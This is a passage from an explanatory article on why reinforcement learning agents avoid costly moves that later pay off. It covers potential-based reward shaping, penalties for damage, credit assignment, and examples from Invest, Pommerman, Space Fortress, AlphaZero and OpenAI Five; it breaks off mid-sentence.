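Consider a game of three moves that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. After discounting, the extra rewards are

- first move: γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- second move: γ × [γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- third move: γ² × [γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

When we add these up, the γΦ(s₁) from the first move cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and γ²Φ(s₂) cancels in the same way. Only γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) remains. In a game of N moves, the sum is

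γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(s₀)

The second term of this telescoping sum depends only on where the game starts, so the agent cannot influence it. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to zero, the first term disappears, and the extra rewards add up to −Φ(s₀) in every game. Expected return is an average over possible games, so it also falls by Φ(s₀) for every policy, and a policy that was 3 points better than another is still 3 points better. In a game that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials stay within a fixed range.

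The same argument works from any mid-game state s. The best return available after each action falls by Φ(s), whether the action is a sacrifice or a safe move, so the ranking of the actions stays the same.

The cancellation also prevents the agent from profiting by going round in circles. Bahrpeyma recalls a 1998 experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles collecting that reward. A fighter that earned points for healing but lost none for injuries could similarly profit by getting hurt on purpose and then healing, but it would gain nothing from this under a health potential.

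### A sacrifice under a health potential

Suppose γ is 1, a win is worth 30 and a draw is worth 0. A fighter with 45 health can win by making an attack that reduces its health by 40, or draw by hiding unharmed until time runs out. The potential equals the fighter's health during the game and zero once the game is over.

| Play | Result | Charge during the game | Charge at the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
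| Attack | +30 | −40 | −5 | −15 |
| Hide | 0 | 0 | −45 | −45 |

The attacker loses 40 points as it is injured. When the game ends, the potential drops to zero, so the attacker loses its last 5 points and the hider loses all 45. Both lose 45 in total, so attacking is ahead by 30, as it would be without any penalty for damage.

Under a plain penalty, the expected gain from a sacrifice has to outweigh the penalty *c*. Here, *c* doesn't affect which play is best, because an agent that keeps its health loses the same amount of reward later. The agent should therefore accept any sacrifice that raises its chance of winning, however slightly, if the win comes equally soon either way.

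### Why the final state needs a potential of zero

Now suppose the programmer forgets the final charge and lets the potential equal health in the last state too. The extra rewards then add up to final health minus starting health. Starting health is 45 for both plays, so we can leave it out of the comparison. Attacking then scores 30 + 5 = 35 and hiding scores 45, so the agent hides.

This mistake is easy to make because the obvious way to penalise damage is to subtract a point for each point of health lost. With γ at 1, that is exactly potential-based shaping without the final deduction.

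*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) shows how badly this can go wrong. In its example, an agent chooses between two final states. One gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Entering the first earns 1,000γ and entering the second earns 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the state with no reward whenever the discount factor γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Almost any practical discount factor is higher.

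Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the extra reward on the last move, but found that this doesn't solve the problem. The fighter's extra rewards would then add up to its health just before the end minus its health at the start, so hiding would again earn the most reward. Instead, the potential has to be zero at the end, so that the extra reward on the last move subtracts the fighter's remaining health.

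The rule also applies when training cuts a game short. If the programmer stops every practice game after 1,000 steps, the state at step 1,000 is a final state for that game and needs a potential of zero. The same state can keep its usual potential in a game that continues past it.

Without discounting, any constant would work as well as zero, provided it was the same for every final state. With γ below 1, a positive constant would be worth more in a short game than in a long one, so the agent would have a reason to finish early.

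If remaining health is part of the true objective, as it may be in a wargame, the reward for it belongs in the ordinary reward, along with the reward for winning. Adding potential-based shaping will then not change which play best balances the two.

### Why the formula includes γ

Another common shortcut is to reward the plain change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s), while the agent discounts its rewards. Losing health later then carries a smaller penalty. With γ at 0.9, the discounted penalty for losing 10 health is 10 if it happens now, but only about 3.5 if it happens ten steps later. This gives the agent a reason to put off the loss, even if taking it now gives a better chance of winning.

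With γ in the formula, the agent receives a small penalty at every step for the health it still has. Take γ = 0.9, and compare a fighter that drops from 20 health to 10 on the first step with one that does so ten steps later. The first fighter's penalty is 9 larger on the first step. The second fighter's is 1 larger on each of the next nine steps and 10 larger on the step after that. Discounted to the start, these later differences come to 5.51 and 3.49, which add up to 9, so the timing of the loss no longer affects the total discounted penalty.

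As a side effect, some small rewards have the wrong sign. With γ = 0.99, a fighter with 45 health loses 0.45 points by standing still, and it still gets a negative reward if it heals by less than about 0.45 health in a step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, show that any potential that can change by arbitrarily small amounts has some problem of this kind. The shaping rewards still cancel over the whole game, but an agent that is learning may react to the wrong signs.

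### Flat penalties

Many simple penalties don't cancel. Suppose a player has five units, each death subtracts 10 points, and a win is worth 30. A win that loses four units then scores −10, while a draw without losses scores 0, so the agent prefers the draw. The designer could fix this by setting the potential to 10 for each living unit and to zero when the game ends. The penalties would then total 50 in both games, so the win would score −20 and the draw −50.

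A fixed penalty for choosing a particular action is harder to add without changing which play is best. Suppose a designer subtracts 5 points whenever a Pokémon uses Explosion. In general, no state potential can reproduce this penalty, because F depends only on the states before and after the move. Two actions that led from one state to the same next state would earn the same F, although the designer penalised only one of them.

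Even a penalty that is the same at every step can change the best play. If a win is worth 30, a draw is worth 0, and each step carries a penalty of 1 with no discounting, an investment that wins after 40 steps scores 30 − 40 = −10, which is worse than the −5 for a draw after 5 steps. Müller and Kudenko point out that adding a constant to every reward is equivalent to giving every state the same potential, including final states, whose potential should be zero. In a game that never ends, the constant would not change the best play.

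Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, which people sometimes overstate. In Bahrpeyma's more careful version, if an extra reward depends only on the transition (the state, the action and the next state) and must be safe whatever the game's rules and ordinary rewards, then it must have the potential-based form, apart from harmless changes of scale. Any other extra reward of this kind would change the best play in some possible game, but it may still be harmless in the game at hand. For example, if a win were worth 100 instead of 30, the victory with four dead units would score 60, and the agent would still choose it over the draw despite the flat penalty.

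### Correcting a penalty only where it misleads

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that some safe extra rewards are not potential-based, and gives a method for producing them. The agent separately estimates the return from the game's own reward and the return from the extra reward. When an action is worse than the agent's current policy by the game's own reward, the method lowers the extra reward, if necessary, until the action also looks worse overall. When the action is at least as good, the method raises the extra reward, if necessary, until the action looks at least as good overall. A penalty for using Explosion could therefore stay in place where exploding is bad and shrink where it is good.

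The method is weak on sacrifices because it relies on the agent's estimates. An agent that hasn't yet learned that a sacrifice wins will estimate it to be a bad move, and the method will then keep the move looking bad. The proof covers the policy that training finally settles on, and assumes that no single change of action would clearly improve it.

Forbes and colleagues tested the method on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where points are so rare that agents usually need a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. The best version started with the uncorrected bonus and phased in the correction during training. It scored significantly higher than an agent whose bonus was never corrected (p = 0.038, with 20 training runs each). Another method, which gradually removed the bonus, did well early on but got worse as the bonus approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

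Another rival method subtracted the whole bonus at the end of each game, which also preserves the best policy in theory. It never scored a point, though Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once. The method failed because of discounting. With γ at 0.99, a deduction made 1,000 steps after the bonus has to be about 23,000 times as large to cancel it, and penalties that large prevented learning. A health potential avoids this because its final deduction is never more than the remaining health. These experiments tested bonuses for exploring, not penalties for damage, but they show that an extra reward can preserve the best policy and still make it impossible to learn.

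### The charge still comes first

The theorem compares the totals of complete games, which a new agent has not yet learned. The first time it tries the sacrificial attack, it loses 40 points. It has not yet experienced the win that follows, or the larger penalty that a fighter receives later if it hides.

In 2003, Eric Wiewiora proved a result, also reviewed by Bahrpeyma, that makes this more precise for Q-learning. A Q-learning agent keeps a table of the estimated return for each action in each state and corrects it after every move. An agent that receives potential-based rewards and starts with zeros in its table behaves the same as an agent without those rewards that starts with Φ(s) in its table. This holds if the agent picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from occasional random moves. A health potential therefore acts as an initial guess that healthy states are good. Experience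 can correct this guess, but an agent that stops trying the attack too early will never get that experience.

How fast an agent learns depends a lot on the potential and the starting estimates. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25-by-25 grid. They set the potential of each square to the best return available from it, which is about as good as guidance can get. The agent learned quickly when its estimates started at zero, but when they started at −1 or 1, it still hadn't learned the task after 100,000 steps.

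Adding a constant to the potential of every state except the final ones doesn't change the best policy in theory, but it made a large difference in tests on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Shifts that raised the reward at each step left the agent's performance close to zero, while the other shifts helped it learn faster than it did without shaping.

Müller and Kudenko's third task, Mountain Car, involves something like a sacrifice. A car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb out, and it loses a point for every step it takes. The potential was the car's speed, so the agent received a penalty whenever it slowed down, which it had to do each time it changed direction. It learned to do so anyway. The agent solved the task reliably in only two of the settings they tried, and both used this potential. The better one had a shift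 that cancelled the point lost at each step. A penalty for a necessary loss therefore does not necessarily stop an agent from learning to accept it, at least when the loss is brief and the agent can try again many times.

A designer may also want to change the potential during training, for example to make health count for less once the agent has learned the basics. Devlin and Kudenko showed in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the guarantee can still hold. The charges cancel as long as each is calculated from the potential in force when the agent leaves a state and the one in force when it arrives in the next.

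Bahrpeyma warns that modern training programs can break this pairing by accident. Many store old moves and learn from them repeatedly. If the program updates the potential of the later state in a stored move but not that of the earlier one, the terms no longer cancel. Updating both restores the right form, but the reward then changes slightly after every update. The theorem doesn't establish how well a neural network can learn from a changing reward, or that shaping will speed up learning at all.

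### Games with several players

When several agents learn at once, there may be no single best policy, because the best policy for each agent depends on what the others do. Game theorists instead look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* that this also holds when each player has their own potential, so one player can be penalised for lost health and another for lost territory. They also proved that any other extra reward based on the states before and after a move can change the equilibria of some game.

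Shaping that keeps the same equilibria can still change which one the agents reach. Grześ discusses a game in which two agents must coordinate. On one branch, they earn 10 if their choices match and lose 10 if they don't. The other branch gives them a safe 9. The outcomes worth 10 and 9 are both equilibria, and shaping can make the agents more likely to try one branch than the other. A large potential on the final state worth −10 makes that outcome an equilibrium too, which is another reason to set final potentials to zero. Devlin and Kudenko report that shaping can improve the joint policy agents reach, as one would expect if it can steer them to a better equilibrium. It could presumably also steer a team to a safe equilibrium and away from one that requires a sacrifice.

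This matters less in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, such as chess. As Lu and colleagues note, a player's expected result is the same in every equilibrium of such a game. An agent that settled on an equilibrium with fewer sacrifices would do just as well against perfect play, but might win less often against opponents who make mistakes.

### Shaping inside AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess and other board games through self-play, learns only from the final result. For each move, it searches possible continuations and uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. In *Integrating Potential-Based Reward Shaping into AlphaZero*, Boeckx and Neyt (2026) tested whether a potential could speed up this learning in Othello, where players flip each other's discs and the one with more discs at the end wins.

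Their potential combined seven rules of thumb, including the difference in discs, the number of available moves and control of the corners. They used it in two ways. In the first, the search added 0.15 times the latest change in potential to the estimated value of each new position. In the second, they also trained the network to predict the potential, which might help it detect useful features of a position. In both cases, the network still learned to predict the real result of the game. Boeckx and Neyt counted how many rounds of training the program needed to win 75 per cent of its games against the highest level they used of Edax, a strong Othello program. They switched the potential off during these test games.

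Adding the potential to the search made learning slightly slower than in the ordinary program. The prediction exercise sometimes helped a little. Only using both made learning consistently faster, and the advantage shrank as the program searched more continuations per move. Boeckx and Neyt suggest that a deeper search finds good strategies without guidance.

The theorem doesn't strictly cover Boeckx and Neyt's change to the search. If the search had added the full potential-based reward at every move and also lowered the estimated value of the last position by its potential, these adjustments would have cancelled out and the search would have chosen the same moves as before. Boeckx and Neyt added only the last change in potential, so a move that gave up discs or a corner could look worse than it was. This may partly explain why that version learned more slowly, but they didn't test this or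 report whether any version of the program made more or fewer sacrifices.

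## Why do learning agents drop a costly move before it pays?

An agent may avoid a good sacrifice even when its reward is correct. Early in training, the agent plays badly after a sacrifice, so it takes the loss every time and rarely gets the benefit. It then makes the move less and less often, and may stop before it has learned how to follow it up.

Take a sacrifice that costs 1 point and earns 10 if the player then finds three correct moves in a row, each from four options. The alternative is a safe move worth 0. A player who finds each correct move with probability q can expect

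−1 + 10q³

Suppose a sacrifice loses 1 point, but finding the three correct moves that follow earns 10. A perfect player gains 9 points overall. A beginner who moves at random has a probability q of 1/4 of finding each move, so it finds all three once in 64 attempts and loses about 0.84 points on average. The sacrifice is worth making only once q exceeds about 0.46, but the agent can practise those three moves only after making the sacrifice. Learning agents usually keep choosing an occasional random action, so they rarely give up a move completely. Still, if this agent makes the sacrifice in one game out of 100 and then plays at random, it will earn the 10 points once in 6,400 games on average.

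Some sacrifices bring a later reward without any follow-up. The agent then has a different problem, *credit assignment*, which is working out which earlier action caused the reward.

### Three bankers

The arcade-style game Invest isolates that second problem. The player collects a few coins worth one point each and can then walk onto one of three bankers. The banker takes some of the player's points, disappears, and comes back later with more. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, used these rules:

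| Banker | Takes | Returns | Delay in steps | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 |

The aim of the game Invest is a high score, and the reward is that score, so it is not a faulty proxy. Investing lowers the score at first, but over a whole game it leads to a higher score than keeping the coins. The best strategy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible.

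Bontrager and colleagues trained five agents with A2C (Advantage Actor-Critic), a common method in which a neural network learns both to choose actions and to estimate future return. At first the agents moved at random, bumped into all three bankers and scored fairly well. Then they learned to avoid the immediate loss, and their scores fell. They stopped using the Blue banker first, then Red, then Green. Later they went back to Green, but not to the other two.

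All five ended up with the same odd routine. The agent collected the coins, invested with Green and waited in a far corner. When Green returned, the agent ran over, invested again and went back to its corner. Standing next to the banker would have earned more, because the agent could have reinvested at once. Bontrager and colleagues compare this to the pigeons that the psychologist B. F. Skinner described in 1948. A machine fed them at regular intervals whatever they did, and they developed elaborate movements, as if these brought the food.

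The agents dropped the bankers in order of delay, longest first. If the size of the payment had mattered most, they would have dropped Red first. At a γ of 0.99, a common setting, dropping Blue is correct, because 10 points after 90 steps are worth only about 4 when the agent pays its 5. Green and Red are still profitable at that γ, so dropping them was a mistake.

The training method helps to explain this. Each update used the actual rewards from only five steps and relied on the network's own estimate for everything after that. Green's payment came 30 steps after the investment, so the network could credit it to the banker only through those estimates. The estimates could predict the payment only if something on the screen showed that it was coming. Walking to the corner took about as long as Green took to return, so the agent's position probably indicated how soon the payment would arrive.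 Bontrager and colleagues suggest that on a larger board the agents might have learned to use the other bankers too.

The A2C agents learned one of the three investments and carried it out inefficiently, but they still averaged 69.6 points, more than five of the six planning programs in the same comparison. The planner Return42 averaged 190.1, greedy search averaged 1.0, and the other four averaged between 3.5 and 17.5.

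In Flower, another game in the study, the agent's performance dropped in a similar way and never recovered. Flowers are worth nothing as seeds and up to 10 points when fully grown. The untrained agent was slow to reach them, which gave them time to grow. As it learned to collect them faster, its score fell. It averaged 229 points, compared with 605 for a planner based on A* search.

### Planners miss these moves too

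Anderson and colleagues had already tested 36 planning programs on an earlier version of Invest, with ten runs each. In that version, Green returned 8 points instead of 5, payments came at random times, and a player whose score went below zero lost. Before each move, the planners try out moves in a simulation of the game, within a time limit, instead of learning from thousands of practice games.

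The planners invested successfully in 124 of 360 runs. Ten planners succeeded in all ten of their runs and eighteen never succeeded, so the result depended mostly on how each program was built. A planner can account for a delayed reward only if its simulated moves reach that far ahead or it has another way to estimate what comes later.

The programs did much worse at SisterSaviour, the game with the three hostages. They rescued all three and then defeated the enemy in only 14 of 360 runs. Four programs accounted for all 14 successes, and the best of them succeeded in six of its ten runs.

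An investment pays off by itself, while a rescuer has to save two more hostages and then win a fight. The success rates, 34 per cent in Invest and 4 per cent in the rescue game, fit the idea that a sacrifice is harder to find when it needs a skilled follow-up. This is weak evidence, though, because the games differ in other ways and Anderson and colleagues counted any profitable investment as a success.

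### Learning to use a bomb

In Pommerman, a research version of the console game Bomberman, whether placing a bomb hurts an agent depends on what it does next. Four agents start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board, separated by wood and solid walls. They can clear the wood and kill opponents only with bombs, which go off about ten steps after being placed. A skilled player walks away before the explosion and loses nothing, but a beginner who places a bomb often dies in the blast.

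In *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019) calculated how often an agent dies if it places one bomb and then moves at random. The probability is about 40 per cent in a typical starting position and 16 per cent even on an empty board. In a narrow corridor, only one of the 5⁹ (nearly two million) possible sequences of moves is safe.

In Pommerman, an agent may need eight bombs to reach its opponents. *Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* (2019) gives the chance of surviving b bombs as (1 − 0.4)ᵇ, or 1.7 per cent for eight. An agent that survives still gets no reward from the game until its opponents are dead. *Pommerman* (2018), the paper that presented the game, reports that placing bombs correlates strongly with losing, although a player needs them to win. Learning agents therefore often settle on never placing a bomb, as *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search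 as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* (2018) reports.

Gao and colleagues used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), another widely used learning method, to train agents against opponents that stood still. They added small rewards for clearing wood and visiting new squares and a larger one for killing an opponent. After five days and about 400,000 games, the agents' success rate was still zero.

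They then added a program that blocked any move certain to kill the agent. With the same learning method and rewards, the agents learned to win. One of them later won about 42 per cent of its games against three copies of a standard hand-written opponent. A player only as strong as those opponents would win about 25 per cent.

The Pommerman agents failed because their own bombs killed them before they could learn what bombs were good for. A rule against moves that are certain to kill the agent suits Pommerman because a good bomb rarely requires the bomber's death. In Pokémon, the same rule would forbid Explosion, which knocks out its user, even when using it would win the game.

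Team games can also cause the opposite mistake of rewarding a useless sacrifice. *Skynet* (2019) describes a game in which an agent kills one opponent and then itself, and its teammate then kills the last opponent. Both teammates receive the reward for winning, so training may encourage the first agent to kill itself again, even though its death didn't help.

### When a missile costs as much as a ship

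In Space Fortress, agents stopped accepting a necessary loss of points partly because their reward was wrong. Psychologists developed this arcade game in the 1980s to study how people acquire skills. The player flies a ship and fires missiles at a fortress. The first ten hits must come more than a quarter of a second apart, or the count goes back to zero. After that, two quick hits destroy the fortress. The player gains 100 points for destroying the fortress, loses 100 if the ship is destroyed, and loses 2 for each missile fired. A perfect attack takes 12 missiles, so the player loses 24 points and gains 100.

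In *Learning Time-Sensitive Strategies in Space Fortress*, Agarwal, Hope and Sycara (2018) clipped rewards to make training more stable. Clipping turns every positive reward into +1 and every negative one into −1. Firing a missile then carries the same penalty as losing the ship, and a perfect attack loses 12 points and earns 1. Clipping would also spoil Invest, because the agent would give up 1 point and get only 1 back.

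Agarwal and colleagues fixed this by lowering the missile penalty to 0.05. They also rewarded each hit that made the fortress more vulnerable and added a bonus of 2 for destroying it. When they restored only the old missile penalty, the agents destroyed no fortresses. A perfect attack would then have earned 13 in rewards and lost 12 in penalties, so one wasted missile would have cancelled the net gain.

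The same three researchers also tried the lower missile penalty without the extra rewards in *Challenges of Context and Time in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Agents trained with A2C and PPO still learned to stop firing, but they may have been right to. A perfect attack gains 1 − 12 × 0.05 = 0.4 before discounting. However, destroying the fortress takes roughly 80 steps from the first missile, and with the paper's γ of 0.99, discounting removes almost all of that gain.

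Adding 1 point for every hit helped only a little, and the PPO agents destroyed about one fortress per game. That reward was the same whether or not the fortress was already vulnerable, so the agents had little reason to switch to the quick double shot. Agarwal and colleagues then rewarded only hits that increased the vulnerability, and added the bonus for destruction. With these rewards, the best PPO agents destroyed more than 40 fortresses per game. Human players averaged 28 in the easier version of the game and 11 in the harder one. The missile penalty stayed at 0.05 throughout, so the agents accepted the same penalty once other rewards reflected what the missiles achieved.

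### How far ahead a beginner has to look

The three games suggest that a learner does well when the best move already looks good to a player who will play badly afterwards. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) tested a precise version of this idea in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*. They used 155 small games and puzzles without chance events, most of them shortened versions of well-known test games. They calculated the value of each action for a player who takes it and then moves at random until the end, and checked whether the action with the highest value was always the best one.

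| Is the highest-valued action under random play always best? | PPO found the best play | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 games | 24 games |
| No | 15 games | 36 games |

PPO succeeded in 77 per cent of the games that met this condition and 29 per cent of those that didn't.

A sacrifice violates the condition whenever random play afterwards fails to exploit it. In the example with three follow-up moves, the sacrifice is worth −0.84 under random play and the safe move is worth 0, so the agent picks the safe move. To find the sacrifice, the agent has to look further ahead before it falls back on random play.

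Laidlaw and colleagues measure this with the *effective horizon*. They imagine a simple program that tries every possible sequence of *k* actions, finishes the game at random *m* times after each sequence, and picks the first action of the sequence with the best average. If the player has A actions to choose from, the effective horizon is

H = k + log_A(m)

for the values of k and m that find the best play with the least work. The number of steps the program needs grows in proportion to Aᴴ. In the example, the best sequence beginning with the sacrifice has these average results:

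| Actions tried in full, including the sacrifice | Average result |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.84 |
| 2 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.50 |
| 4 | +9.00 |

The program must try all sequences of three actions before the sacrifice looks better than the safe move. That makes 64 sequences instead of 4, and each extra follow-up move tends to multiply that number. The corridor in Pommerman is an extreme case because all nine moves have to be right.

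Delaying rewards doesn't necessarily lengthen the effective horizon. If each correct move earns a point but all the points arrive at the end, playing randomly to the end still shows which first move was better. Invest should be fairly easy by this measure, since a player who invests with Green and then wanders still gets the 5 points. The A2C agents struggled because they learned from five steps at a time, while this program adds up the rewards of whole games.

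Laidlaw and colleagues did not sort their games by whether they require a sacrifice, so the 29 per cent is not a success rate for sacrifices. Their measure, the effective horizon, also does not account for generalization, an agent's ability to use in one position what it learned in a similar one. Still, in the games that PPO solved, the effective horizon was a better predictor of how long PPO took than the four earlier measures they compared it with. Its rank correlation was 0.81, against 0.69 for the best of the others.

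### Paying the agent at the right moment

If an agent fails to connect a reward with the move that earned it, the designer can shift the reward toward that move. *Return redistribution* does this automatically, and *RUDDER* (2018) is the best-known method. As *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) explains, RUDDER trains a second network to predict, after every step, the game's final return. The agent's new reward for a step is the change in that prediction. These changes add up to the predicted final return, which is close to the real one if the network predicts well.

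When an agent in Invest gives 3 points to Green, a good predictor's estimate already includes the 5 points expected to follow, so it immediately rises by 2.

| Event | Original reward | Ideal redistributed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Agent pays Green | −3 | +2 |
| Agent waits | 0 | 0 |
| Green returns | +5 | 0 |

The agent no longer has to connect two events 30 steps apart, because the second network has done that. The method suits Invest, at least in principle, since the untrained agents used all three bankers and would have given the predictor plenty of examples. In RUDDER's own tests with an adjustable delay, its learning time rose only from about 3,500 practice games at a delay of 10 to about 3,900 at a delay of 35. Over the same range, ordinary Q-learning went from about 66,000 games to 383,000, and a method that learned from each game's total reward went from about 11,000 to 50,000.

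Return redistribution would help a beginner in Pommerman much less. The predictor learns from the agent's own games, in which bombs are often fatal, so its prediction falls when the agent places one. The agent then receives the penalty immediately instead of ten steps later. Similarly, the redistributed reward for the three-move sacrifice would be about −0.84, which is the correct value for a player who cannot yet follow it up.

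A simple form of reward redistribution, reviewed in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023), divides the return equally among all the steps of a game. An investment then gets more credit than other actions only because games with more investments tend to score higher. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) uses a more elaborate method, which decides where to place the reward from a graph of how events explain one another, without changing the total. *RREDCoT* (2026) applies redistribution to language models that reason in steps, and points out that estimating the exact value of each segment would require generating many possible continuations. This would make training too slow or force the designer to divide the reasoning into fewer, longer segments.

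### Exploring more

Another remedy is an *exploration bonus*, which is extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. Agents usually need one in Montezuma's Revenge. In Invest, the agents had used every banker by accident before they learned to avoid them, so they did not need help finding the investments. A bonus might have kept them investing longer, but it would not have indicated which payment came from which banker.

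Pommerman is harder still. Gao and colleagues gave agents a small exploration bonus of 0.001 for entering a square they had not visited recently, but the agents still never won without help. A larger bonus for bombs would have made them place more bombs and die more often. Agarwal and colleagues argue that an agent playing Space Fortress has to explore different timings of its shots, and that a bonus for new places or pictures doesn't encourage this. Anderson and colleagues add that a designer could build a game that punishes curiosity, which would mislead an agent rewarded for it.

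### Practising the follow-up first

An agent can also learn the follow-up before it has to decide whether to sacrifice. *Using Monte Carlo Tree Search as a Demonstrator within Asynchronous Deep RL* mentions a method that builds a series of exercises from a single demonstration, if training can start from any position. The agent first practises from a position near the end, then from earlier and earlier ones.

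In the three-move example, the agent would start with one correct move left to find and a 1 in 4 chance of guessing it. After learning that move, it would start one move earlier, again with only one new move to find. By the time it had to choose between the sacrifice and the safe move, its q would be close to 1 and the sacrifice would be worth about 9. Moving the start backward through a demonstration is the most direct remedy for a sacrifice that needs a skilled follow-up. But someone has to supply the demonstration, and a demonstrator who never sacrifices cannot show the agent how a sacrifice leads to a gain.

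An easier version of the game can serve the same purpose. Agarwal and colleagues first trained some agents on a version of Space Fortress in which the ship always points at the fortress, so the agents could learn when to fire before they learned to steer. In the harder version, the better of their two networks destroyed 40 fortresses per game with this earlier training and 30 without it.

The effective horizon also accounts for prior training. If a trained player finishes the games instead of a random one, a sacrifice may look good with little lookahead. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO with previously trained policies in 82 of their games and report that the effective horizon accurately predicted the change in learning time.

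### Exact credit for a weak player

Recent research on credit assignment deals mainly with language models that carry out long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reviews 69 papers published between January 2024 and July 2026. A popular approach gives every step of an attempt the same credit, based on whether the attempt succeeded. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (2026) explains that useless steps therefore gain credit from a success and useful steps lose it after a failure. A sound sacrifice would lose credit if the player later lost the game for another reason. Such errors average out over enough games, but repeating long tasks takes a lot of resources.

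*Learning from Environmental Feedback* adds credit for each step based partly on the environment's immediate response. This may help when a useful step gets a good response. But it could make an agent more likely to drop a sacrifice, because the immediate response to losing a piece is bad.

A more exact method is to return to the position before a move, play on many times with the move and many times with an alternative, and compare the average results. Zhang proves that this gives an unbiased estimate of the difference the move makes if both sets of games start from the same state and continue under the same conditions. It may be impossible to tell from records alone even whether a move helped or hurt, if the agent's choice depended on something the records leave out. Replaying positions is convenient in computer games because a program can usually save and restore a position exactly.

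Under Zhang's definition, the estimate applies only to the player who continues the games. The three-move sacrifice gets a credit of −0.84 when a random player continues and +9 when a perfect player does, and both figures are correct. Better credit assignment can therefore solve the problem in Invest, but a beginner in Pommerman also has to get better at surviving its bombs.

Even an agent that identifies a delayed effect may not act on it. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had 16 leading language models run the buying desk of a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. Only three earned more on average than a simple fixed buying rule. In a closer study of nine models, each bought 5 to 42 per cent less produce than the rule did, and runs that bought less tended to earn less.

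In some of the simulations, customers who received too little ordered less in the following weeks. A model could prevent this by buying emergency supplies at about two and a half times the wholesale price, giving up money now to keep later orders. In 69 of 323 such runs, the models wrote down that their own short deliveries had caused the falling orders, but they protected all their customers within three days in only 12 of those 69.

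These models had not trained on the simulation, so their failure doesn't show how training makes an agent drop a costly move. Bansal and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, partly on situations saved from earlier runs. On a business it had not seen, it withdrew protection from customers 1.0 times per run instead of 5.8, and the share of runs that lost more than $10,000 fell from 25 to 8 per cent. Profit rose by an average of $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so it is unclear whether keeping the protection made the business more profitable overall.

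## How did agents trained with penalties for damage and death play?

OpenAI Five, the best-documented of these agents, played aggressively. This team of five neural networks beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2 in April 2019. During its ten months of training, each character received a penalty for dying. The developers published the size of that penalty and of the other rewards, so we can work out which sacrifices were worth making. In a smaller experiment, agents became passive when their designers increased the weight on losses.

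### The rewards in Dota 2

In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero, who earns gold and experience, grows stronger, and returns after a delay when killed. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy base. OpenAI Five chose an action every 0.133 seconds, or about 20,000 times in a 45-minute game. It learned through self-play with PPO, playing 80 per cent of its games against its current version and the rest against older ones.

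Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021), in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, list the rewards. The team picked them at the start of the project from its own knowledge of the game and made only minor changes later. These are some of them:

| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | +5 | Every hero on the team |
| Taking the enemy ancient from full health to none | +5 | Every hero on the team |
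| Destroying one of the outermost towers | +2.25 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying a barracks | +6 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining 100 gold | +0.6 | The hero who gains it |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The hero who makes the kill |
| Going from full health to none | −2 | The hero who is hurt |
| Dying | −1 | The hero who dies |

A kill already brings so much gold and experience that the developers gave the kill itself a negative reward to reduce the total.

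The penalty for losing a given amount of health increases as a hero weakens. A hero with a fraction *x* of its full health has a health score of (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴)/2, and the reward is twice the change in that score. Losing the first fifth of its health reduces a hero's reward by about 0.20, while losing the last fifth reduces it by about 0.79. A hero that heals regains this reward, much as it would under a health potential, but it never regains the point it loses for dying. Berner and colleagues modelled their rewards loosely on potential-based shaping and note that its guarantee does not apply to these rewards.

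The developers then subtracted the average reward of the five enemy heroes from each hero's reward, so one team's gain was always the other's loss. They also multiplied every reward except the one for winning by 0.6 for each ten minutes of play, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that most of the reward would otherwise come from that stage. The penalty for a death therefore fell from 1 at the start to 0.22 after 30 minutes and 0.10 after 45.

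### How much a death has to achieve

Dying carries a penalty of 1. After the subtraction, winning heroes receive 5 and losing heroes receive −5, so a death breaks even if it raises the chance of winning by 10 percentage points, or by only about 2 points after 30 minutes. Without the subtraction, the 10-point threshold would be 20.

Discounting raises the threshold again. Berner and colleagues take the usual horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps and convert it to seconds of game time:

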